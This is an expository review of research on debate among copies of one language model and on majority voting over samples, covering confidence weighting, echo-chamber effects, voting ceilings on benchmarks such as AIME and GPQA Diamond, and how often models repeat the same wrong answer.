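Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting model but let each copy report its confidence along with its answer. Each answer then adds its confidence, instead of one full unit, to the weights. They argue that if correct answers tend to come with higher confidence, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. This makes the belief a submartingale, a sequence whose expected next value is never below its current value. The example in which wrong answers add half a unit is a case of this, with confidence 1 for correct answers and 0.5 for wrong ones.

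Their proof contains a gap, because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. In one counterexample, two copies each begin with weights of 0.5 on the correct answer and 0.5 on a wrong one. Correct answers have confidence 1 in 60% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, for an average of 0.604, while wrong answers always have confidence 0.5. Although correct answers have higher confidence on average, the expected belief in the correct answer falls slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.496. The theorem holds under the stronger condition that correct answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence.

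In practice, confidence must also separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A model could report 90% confidence on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and be correct exactly that often, while giving the same confidence to every answer on any one question. It would be perfectly calibrated, but all the answers to a question would still count equally, and the debate would again be a martingale. If the copies share a misconception, they may even be more confident in the wrong answer.

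Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B to report confidence from 0 to 10 and to use the other copies' scores when revising an answer. The training rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. At one stage the copies stopped discussing the others' reasoning and gave only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think".

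They also changed how a debate begins. Their software draws ten answers and picks five that include as many different answers as possible, instead of taking the first five. This raised coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct opening answer, from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Drawing ten answers instead of five would account for some of the increase. The method can also turn a correct majority into a minority. If seven of the ten answers are correct and the other three are different wrong answers, the selected five contain at most two correct answers.

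With both changes, debate was more accurate than a plain vote for both models on all eight sets of questions. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points and averaged about 2.4 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. But the copies had also been trained to choose correct answers, so a better comparison is with a version that had that training and the same varied openings, but no reward for confidence. The version with the reward was more accurate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by about 2.0 points on average for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. This supports the claim that informative confidence helps, but it does not show how well untrained copies would do.

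One of their printed debates includes a correction that neither counting votes nor confidence would favour. Five copies had to name the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon, which is third quarter. Two answered "waning crescent", two answered "full", and one answered correctly, with a confidence of 2 out of 10. A copy that had answered "full" then switched to third quarter, citing the lone copy's reasoning. Its new explanation was partly confused, but it seems to have responded to the content of the argument. A single case cannot show how common such corrections are.

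### Echo chambers

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), predict a stronger pull toward the majority. In their model, a copy reads the question and the other answers, infers the idea behind them (which they call a latent concept), and writes its own answer from that idea. The probability of each idea is updated as follows:

P(idea | question, answers) ∝ P(idea | question) × P(answer 1 | idea) × … × P(answer n | idea)

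Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The terms multiply, so repeated answers quickly outweigh the rest. Suppose a copy gives the correct idea a probability of 0.80 from the question alone, but each answer it reads is twice as likely under a wrong idea as under the correct one. The wrong idea's probability rises to 0.67 after three such answers and 0.94 after six. In the counting model, with starting weights of 4 for the correct idea and 1 for the wrong one, it would reach only 0.50 and 0.64.

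Estornell and Liu use this model to show that as the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the copies' most likely idea approaches zero. They also show that as the number of similar answers grows, what a copy writes next comes to depend only on the idea behind those answers. They call this an echo chamber, or "tyranny of the majority".

They also prove that the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more of its members share a misconception. They define a misconception as a wrong idea that, according to the model, explains more than half of the questions on a topic better than the true idea does. In one example, several models connect the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia but treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, so they all answer incorrectly and repeat the same confusion when they debate.

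These results rest on two assumptions. The first is that once a copy has inferred an idea, its answer depends only on that idea and its weights, so the question and the other copies' arguments have no further influence. The second is that each answer is independent evidence for the idea behind it. Copies of one model violate the second assumption when they share errors, because six repetitions of the same mistake contain little more information than one. A copy that allowed for this would give much less weight to a large majority. The echo chamber therefore depends on copies treating repetition as independent confirmation.

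To test this, the researchers gave models eleven answers to a question and varied how many supported a chosen target answer, which was often wrong. In arithmetic, for example, the target was the correct result minus 30. The more answers supported the target, the more likely the models were to repeat it. This pull toward the majority does not establish that the probabilities multiply as the formula requires, because the counting model also predicts it.

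Estornell and Liu also tested a form of explicit checking in which a model lists the errors in each answer and writes a corrected version before the next round. This raised accuracy from 33% to 49% when six copies of Llama 3 debated arithmetic problems. It made almost no difference to Llama 3 on general-knowledge and reading questions, and Mistral's arithmetic accuracy fell from 19% to 17%. Checking can help even when the checker has the same weights as the copies it corrects, but the benefit varies with the model and the task.

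### Debaters with identical knowledge

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) examines how much two models can gain from each other's knowledge when they debate before a judge, as in the safety proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The paper represents each model's knowledge as a subspace (a flat region such as a line or plane) of the space of possible outputs. A fixed direction in that space represents what the judge values, and an output scores higher the further it extends in that direction.

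Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let η measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. The advantage of debate over the stronger model is then

advantage = √(K² + η²) − K

With K = 0.6, a small amount of private knowledge (η = 0.1) adds only about 0.008 to the score, while η = 0.6 adds about 0.249. If the two models have identical knowledge, η is zero and there is no advantage. Adding more debaters with the same knowledge does not help.

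This fits copies of one model well, since identical weights give them identical subspaces. However, the formula compares the best possible outcome of a debate with the best output one model could produce, and it assumes that a single model already finds that output. A real copy often answers a question wrongly on one run and correctly on another, and debate might help it find or recognise the better answer without adding any knowledge. Young's result therefore rules out gains from pooling knowledge among identical copies, but leaves open gains from searching and checking. It also would not cover copies that read different documents, since their knowledge would differ.

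### Predictions that separate the models

The models make different predictions about which answers change during a debate. The table compares three rules in a one-round debate among three copies, with a total starting weight of 5. It includes wrong majorities that are corrected and correct majorities that collapse.

| Rule | Expected accuracy of a copy that starts at 0.6 | Expected accuracy of a copy that starts at 0.4 | Corrections, starting at 0.6 | Collapses, starting at 0.6 |
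|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers count equally | 0.600 | 0.400 | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Wrong answers count half | 0.644 | 0.445 | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Every copy adopts the opening majority | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all debates. When all answers count equally, corrections and collapses are almost equally common. But only 35% of these debates start with a wrong majority, so 47% of wrong majorities become correct, while only 26% of correct majorities become wrong. Comparing only those two rates would suggest that the copies were correcting errors, although no copy had checked anything. A fair test has to account for how many debates start with each kind of majority.

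The clearest evidence would come from questions on which the correct answer starts with fewer votes than a wrong one. If copies can check one another's reasoning, their accuracy should rise on these questions too. If they follow the majority, it should fall. Averaging over all questions can hide this difference. Suppose accuracy starts at 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. If copies adopt the majority answer, gains on the first half cancel losses on the second, and average accuracy stays at 0.5, as the martingale model also predicts. The flat averages that Choi and colleagues report therefore cannot show whether copies fit the martingale model or follow the majority.

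*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate with a vote among three answers from Llama 3.1-8B on 300 questions that require combining several facts, and grouped the questions by how much the opening answers disagreed. On the 127 questions where all three answers agreed, debate turned 18 correct results into wrong ones and 17 wrong results into correct ones. These changes nearly cancel out, and so many reversals are hard to reconcile with a strong echo chamber. However, a moderator gave the final verdict in these debates, so they do not directly test the mathematical models' predictions for a closing vote. Debate had a net benefit only on questions where all three answers differed and a vote could only pick one arbitrarily.

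## Sampling experiments on how far voting raises accuracy

Researchers can estimate the voting ceiling, the accuracy voting would reach with unlimited samples, by drawing many answers to each question and checking whether the most frequent one is correct. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) did this in *Best-of-∞* for eleven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with up to 32 billion parameters, collecting at least 80 answers per question from each model.

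The experiments used four tests. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 each have 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier for these models than the AIME problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each.

### Estimated ceilings for eleven models

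In all 35 combinations of model and test, the estimated ceiling was higher than the average accuracy of a single sample. The difference ranged from 0.3 to 23.0 percentage points. The table gives single-sample accuracy and the estimated ceiling, in percent, for the six models that took all four tests (AIME 2024 is left out):

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 → 90.0 | 64.2 → 72.2 | 92.8 → 96.0 |
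| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 → 83.3 | 65.8 → 72.7 | 87.8 → 94.4 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 → 80.0 | 67.0 → 70.7 | 94.7 → 95.0 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7 → 76.7 | 66.1 → 69.2 | 94.5 → 96.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0 → 73.3 | 58.4 → 62.6 | 93.8 → 95.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 → 90.0 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 95.4 → 96.0 |

MetaStone-S1-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B have almost the same single-sample accuracy on AIME 2025, but their estimated ceilings are ten points apart. The invented populations A, B and C differed in the same way. Ten points is only three problems on a test of this size, so small differences between models mean little.

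The gains on GPQA Diamond, between 1.2 and 8.0 points, were smaller than those on AIME 2025. The format is probably one reason. Wrong answers to an AIME problem can be spread over hundreds of numbers, but a GPQA Diamond question has only three wrong options, so one of them can more easily get the most votes.

The estimates have errors. If two answers are almost equally likely, the leader among 80 samples may not be the more likely one. The researchers also removed answers that their program could not read, which helped some of the weaker models.

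It can take many samples to get close to the ceiling. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 votes on all four tests. Komiyama and colleagues use fewer samples by stopping on each question once the evidence for the leading answer is strong enough. On MATH-500, this method matched the accuracy of a fixed 10-sample vote with an average of three samples per question, and that of a fixed 100-sample vote with an average of about ten. It saves computation on questions where the samples quickly agree, but it does not raise the ceiling.

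### Correct answers that lose the vote

Coverage can be well above the ceiling, because the correct answer only has to appear once, not be the most common answer. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B made 85 attempts at each of the 30 problems and solved 29 of them at least once, while its vote was correct on 27. Phi-4-reasoning, with 160 attempts at each problem, also covered 29, but its vote was correct on only 25. Neither model solved problem 15, where the correct answer was 735 and both gave 147 most often.

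The counts support the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues that wrong answers tend to scatter. On five of the 25 problems that Phi-4's vote got right, the correct answer got less than half the votes. On problem 30 it led with only 30%. On problem 22, however, 28% of the samples were correct and the wrong answer 60671 won. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so 60671 was impossible, although the prompt did not mention this limit. If impossible answers had been discarded, the correct answer might have won, depending on how the remaining votes were spread.

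On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses can inflate coverage, the share of questions that at least one sample answers correctly. With five samples from GPT-OSS-20B, Komiyama and colleagues found coverage of 91.0% and vote accuracy of 85.4% on AIME 2025. On GPQA Diamond the figures were 86.0% and 70.1%, a much larger gap. But part of the GPQA Diamond coverage is luck, because someone who guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries.

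Lucky guesses are much less of a problem on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the results of 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 of these problems:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

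Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%. As a check, it picked ten problems that none of the 32 runs had solved and tried each 100 more times, but none of these attempts succeeded. Some of the unsolved problems may have been faulty.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had earlier studied coverage, which is the accuracy a user could achieve with a perfect way of recognising correct answers. Voting has no such way of recognising them, so its accuracy can stop rising while coverage continues to grow.

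### Smaller gains for stronger models

Voting usually adds fewer points when a model is already accurate. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares one sample with a vote among 16 for three sizes of the model Qwen2.5. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.1 → 80.9 | 44.1 → 55.8 |
| 3 billion | 84.4 → 89.0 | 55.7 → 69.3 |
| 7 billion | 90.1 → 93.4 | 67.9 → 74.4 |

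On GSM8K, the accuracy gain from voting fell from 10.8 points for the smallest model to 3.3 for the largest, but voting removed about a third of the errors for both models. On MATH-500, it removed between 20% and 31% of the errors, with no steady decline as the models grew. Much of the fall in gains therefore occurred because the larger models made fewer errors for voting to remove.

Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that the method has become wasteful because strong models solve most test questions in one pass. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98% of MATH-500 problems correctly with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Using 15 samples took about 15 times the computation and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. This cut errors by four fifths, which could justify the extra computation where mistakes have serious consequences.

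Loo also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, on 250 questions. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, going from one sample to 20 raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, the equivalent of one question. On MATH-500, accuracy rose until about 10 samples and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo suggests that extra samples introduced mistakes on problems the model had already solved.

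The evidence for a real decline is weak. The paper gives no error bars. Even if no answers changed from wrong to right, at least six of the 250 would have to change from right to wrong for a standard paired test to find a significant difference at the 5% level. That would be a drop of 2.4 points, which is more than a slight decline.

The explanation would not work for a plain vote either, because extra votes make a correct answer more secure on any question where it leads. But Loo had a second model read the samples and choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so any decline there was could have come from that model's difficulty in handling 20 solutions at once.

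*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) has a clearer example of voting making errors more likely. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether coding agents' work met yes-or-no criteria. On about 80% of the criteria, the model was right in most of its nine runs, and a vote among seven runs was correct 99.6% of the time. On the other 20%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. It reached 0% with nine only because the researchers had used the same nine runs to group the criteria. Overall accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added, as Chen and colleagues observed with GPT-3.5.

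The strongest models may make too few errors on ordinary tests to measure any effect of voting. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. With one sample per question, they scored 98.8%, 97.9% and 98.6%, or roughly 12 to 22 errors each. Ku found no meaningful effect from voting among five samples.

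### Losses on most questions and a higher average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among 64:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
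| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Before analysing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna publicly predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them. The rates on those questions were 60.3% and 65.6%.

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average if it gains enough on the rest. Suppose one sample is correct 10% of the time on six questions out of ten, where the most common answer is wrong, and 70% of the time on the other four. Average accuracy with one sample is 34%. A vote over many samples loses 10 points on each of the six questions and gains 30 on each of the four, which raises the average to 40%.

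The real results have the same pattern. Bahuguna calculated that an ideal rule, which used the answer key to choose between one sample and 64 votes on each question, would score 0.462 for Qwen and 0.410 for Llama. These figures imply that Qwen lost about 16 points on average on the questions where voting hurt, and gained about 33 on the questions where the vote was correct. For Llama, the average loss was about 15 points and the average gain about 44.

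The share of questions that voting hurts also depends on how Bahuguna measured it. For nearly every question, Bahuguna calculated the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from one vote over all the samples, so it is either 0 or 1. If that vote is wrong, voting has lowered accuracy if even one sample was right. The measure is therefore essentially the gap between coverage and vote accuracy. Coverage works out to about 93% for Qwen and 97% for Llama, while their votes were correct on 37% and 31% of the questions.

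High coverage is unsurprising on a four-option test. A model that gives the correct letter on a question only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of giving it at least once in 64 samples. The high rates therefore mainly reflect how often the vote was wrong, and they include many questions that a single sample had little chance of getting right.

A user who cannot tell the questions apart would still have done slightly better, on average, by voting on all of them. For Qwen, however, the gain came entirely from the 47 questions outside the 151. On the 151, its accuracy was 0.318 with both one sample and 64. Llama's accuracy on the same questions rose from 0.252 to 0.305, though its single samples were barely better than random guessing.

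### Attempts to predict when voting helps

If software could identify the questions on which voting lowers accuracy, it could take a single sample on those questions and vote on the rest. Bahuguna tried to identify them without an answer key, first by using agreement among the samples. If at least six of eight samples agreed, the software returned their answer. Otherwise it took a vote among 64. This rule was almost exactly as accurate as voting on every question (0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama), but it needed only about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

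The rule was unlikely to do better, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 will usually return the same answer. Stopping early therefore saves samples but does not avoid errors that the samples share.

Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. On questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on questions where fewer than half of its samples agreed. Llama's high-agreement group had only 35 questions, and Bahuguna has no explanation for this result.

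Agreement among samples can be a less reliable sign of correctness in a more capable model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often, with average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82, but GPT-4.1 was no more accurate. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.19 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for GPT-4.1 mini.

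Bahuguna also tried entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The software averaged entropy over all the tokens of four samples and took a full vote only if the average was high. On the 151 questions, this was no better than always taking a full vote, even though Bahuguna had chosen the cutoff using the same questions. A typical answer has about 600 tokens, and only one is the chosen letter, so the average mostly measures how predictable the prose is.

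To avoid that problem, Bahuguna drew new samples from Qwen and compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely option. Even when a sample disagreed with the leading answer, the odds in favour of its chosen letter were typically hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Very high confidence was slightly more common among correct samples across different questions, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, so this kind of confidence would not help a vote choose between them.

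Another method estimated the best number of votes from a few samples, using the mixture of easy and hard questions that Chen and colleagues describe. It initially seemed to beat a simpler rule, but Bahuguna later marked this result as unsupported because it depended too much on which samples the program happened to draw.

Bahuguna estimates that even a perfect choice of how many votes to take on each question would add only 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's. Both models would remain below 50%, despite coverage above 90%. When the most common answer to a question is wrong, the best this method can do is take one sample, which may be correct.

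### Evidence on current models

The rates of 56.6% and 65.7% come from two small models that answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. One was unavailable from the hosting service, and the other two needed longer outputs than the budget allowed.

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama and colleagues tested six reasoning models on GPQA Diamond and found that very large votes were wrong on between 27% and 37% of the questions, depending on the model. A very large vote can lower accuracy on a question only if a wrong answer leads or ties, so voting did not lower accuracy on most of the questions for any of the six models.

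For the strongest models, a wrong answer can lead on even fewer questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond. A wrong answer can lead only if Q is at most one half. If 96% is the average accuracy of a single sample, Q can be that low on at most 8% of the questions, since a larger share would pull the average below 96%. Voting might still correct none of the errors, because the model could give the same wrong answer every time on 4% of the questions.

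Few published results appear to show how accuracy changes with the number of votes for the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems in the hardest tier, but that figure is coverage, the share of problems that at least one run solved, and not the accuracy of a vote among the runs.

The closest evidence on voting comes from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, in which Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options, and made three variants of each kind. They compared the answers to the three variants with the answer to the original.

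The models were correct in about 91% of these comparisons. Of the errors, 60% came with high agreement, which Zhang and colleagues define as a score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. These cases make up nearly half of all the errors, and a vote among the variants could not have corrected any of them.

Agreement still helped predict errors, with an error rate of about 6% when agreement was high and 34% when it was low. However, the experiment does not measure how accuracy changes with the number of votes, because Zhang and colleagues mostly altered the questions instead of repeatedly sampling answers to the same prompt. Their 23,170 comparisons also reuse the same 800 questions, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with that many independent comparisons.

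## Measurements of how often one model repeats the same wrong answer

A vote can outweigh wrong answers that scatter, but it cannot outweigh one wrong answer that most copies share. To measure how often a model's wrong answers coincide, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a collision index. For a single question, this is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, then

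collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers

Eight wrong samples form 28 pairs. If six give one answer and two give another, 15 + 1 = 16 pairs match and the index is 16/28, or about 0.57. If all eight answers are different, the index is 0.

The index adds information to the error correlation ρ, which depends only on whether each copy is right or wrong. Suppose three of eight samples are correct. If the other five all give the same wrong answer, the index is 1 and that answer wins the vote. If they split 2–2–1, the index is 0.2 and the correct answer wins with three votes.

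The number of options also affects the index. Two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time on a four-option question and a ninth of the time on a ten-option question, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

### One set of weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training data, training methods and size, so a comparison between them cannot show what the reasoning itself does. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, avoids this problem because users can switch its reasoning mode on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes and drew eight samples for each of 1,171 questions at temperature 0.6. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AIME, AMC (an easier competition in the same series as AIME) and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam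 questions with up to ten options. The collision index changed as follows when reasoning was switched on:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. Two models supply all ten comparisons, so they are not independent, and the 1-in-1,024 probability that ten independent comparisons would all rise by chance does not apply. Four of the ten increases have 95% intervals that include zero. The main evidence is that the index rose for both models on every test.

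The two modes also get different questions wrong. On MATH-500, for example, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 25 questions with reasoning on and to 117 with reasoning off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, with a median increase of 0.124.

The paper's count of distinct answers is a less convincing measure of diversity. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on, which Althoubi presents as a loss of diversity. But 16% of its samples were wrong with reasoning off, compared with about 4% with it on, so it would have given fewer distinct answers with reasoning on even if its errors had been just as scattered. The collision index avoids this problem because it uses only the wrong samples.

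The 8B model still wrote some reasoning with the mode off. Its output on MATH-500 averaged about 1,200 tokens, enough for a worked solution, compared with about 5,250 with the mode on. The experiment therefore mostly compares shorter reasoning with longer reasoning. More reasoning may not always concentrate the answers further. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

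### Why voting remained about as useful

If wrong answers coincide more often, voting should work less well on questions that the model usually gets wrong. However, reasoning also reduced the share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6% over the ten comparisons. The 8B model's share fell from 80% to 17% on AIME, but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA Diamond.

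Althoubi measured how much voting improved accuracy on MATH-500 in eight models: two Olmo-3 reasoning models, two Gemma-3 models without a reasoning mode, and Qwen3 models with each mode counted as a separate model. A vote among eight samples raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points in the four reasoning models and 3.5 points in the others. But the reasoning models had less room to improve, because their accuracy with one sample was already about 96%, compared with 86% for the others. The gain from voting was 25.0% of the distance to perfect accuracy for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others.

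The close match is partly luck, since the figures for individual models ranged from 17% to 32% and the smallest gain was three problems out of 500. For the Qwen3 pairs alone, voting captured 31% of the available gain with reasoning on and 32% with it off in the 8B models, and 29% and 30% in the 32B models. On the other four tests combined, it captured 16% in the reasoning models and 9% in the others. These results give no reason to think that reasoning makes voting less useful.

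Voting may still work less well for reasoning models on the questions where errors most affect the result. When one to three of the eight samples were correct, the vote returned the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A higher collision rate would produce such a difference, but this one could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

### Weighting votes by confidence

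Giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident might help. Althoubi tried six signals as weights, including the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the output and the number of hedging words such as "maybe", and also tried a learned combination of all six. Across eight models and five tests, this gave 280 comparisons with a plain vote. None showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Even without the correction, only five reached the 5% level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

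The weighted vote agreed with the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, so the two differed on an average of fewer than four questions per combination. To pass the corrected threshold, a method would have needed to change at least 13 results, all for the better, so the experiment could not have detected a small benefit. Where the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time, and the average improvement on MATH-500 was 0.15 percentage points. The experiment did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples.

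What a confidence signal means can also depend on whether reasoning is on. In the learned combination for the 8B model, a high probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. If the reasoning settles the answer in advance, as Bahuguna inferred, the token probability mostly measures how firmly the reasoning points to that answer, whether right or wrong. The reversal comes from a single fit without error bars and did not occur in the 32B model.

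### Errors that appear in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the extreme case, which it calls a self-consistent error, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. For each question, the researchers took one greedy answer and 15 random samples at temperature 0.5, and used a language model to check whether all 16 had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA) questions.

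Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Voting can therefore correct a smaller share of the errors that larger models make. The exact number depends on the temperature.

Tan and colleagues also tested error detectors. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On SciQ, a detector that looks for differences in meaning between samples scored 0.88 on Llama 3.1-8B's varying errors and 0.46 on its self-consistent errors. The definition of self-consistent errors makes this drop almost inevitable, because samples that all agree contain no differences to find.

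The performance of a second detector, trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations, fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79. The activations evidently contain some information about correctness that a count of the answers does not.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Less extreme agreement can also be misleading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 students on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Across all models, tests and prompts, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

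Agreement was more informative in other experiments. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that, during one training run of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, the chance that the majority answer was correct fell almost linearly as it received fewer votes. For the Qwen3 pairs, Althoubi measured AUROC scores for agreement of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.74 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Agreement can thus help decide which answers to check first, even on tests where an answer with high agreement is often wrong.

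Agreement was slightly less informative with reasoning on. The 8B model's score on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off. This drop is consistent with a higher collision index, although which setting scored higher varied between tests.

### How much a fixed preference explains

High agreement on a wrong answer could arise because that answer is the most likely one for the question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement such a fixed preference can explain. For each batch of samples whose winning answer was wrong, they used other batches for the same question to estimate the model's accuracy on it and how the model divides its errors among the wrong answers. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and divided the winning answer's average share of the simulated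 votes by its actual share. They call this ratio the mechanical coverage. A value of 1 means that the fixed preference accounts for all of the agreement.

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, for example, the published values imply that a winning wrong answer received about 87% of the votes on average. If the wrong votes had been spread evenly over the wrong options, it would have received less than 40%. With the estimated preferences, the simulated share was about 79%, so the coverage was about 0.92.

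| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

Probability theory predicts values near 1, because samples from the same weights and prompt are independent once the question is fixed. Some values are slightly above 1 because the researchers had to estimate the preferences from a limited number of votes.

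The lower values for GPT-4.1 suggest that its preferences changed between batches. Zhang and colleagues took those batches from the student data in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, where students wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model version. A wrong answer that is popular under one student's prompt may be less popular under another's. When the researchers let preferences vary between batches, their simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data did.

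All the GPT-4.1 results came from the students, while the researchers collected the open-weight results with a fixed prompt and temperature. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the model family or the sampling protocol caused the difference. Running GPT-4.1 under the fixed protocol would separate the two effects.

Models can also consistently prefer a wrong answer to a factual question. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models answered such questions without writing out reasoning, and voting among 8, 16, 32 or 64 samples had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

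### Designs that can separate the causes

A fixed preference explains why samples agree, but not why the model prefers a wrong answer. Several causes could produce the same votes, and each requires a different comparison to isolate it:

| Possible cause | Comparison that can isolate it |
|---|---|
| Longer written reasoning | The same weights with the reasoning mode on and off |
| A stage of training | Weights saved before and after that stage, with the same questions, prompts and temperature |
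| False claims in the training data | Models trained in the same way with and without those claims |
| Difficulty of the questions | Questions on which the compared models have the same success probability |
| A misleading option | The same question with that option replaced, or with no options |
| Position of the options | The same options in several orders, with votes counted by content |
| A wrong answer key | Experts who solve the question without seeing the key |

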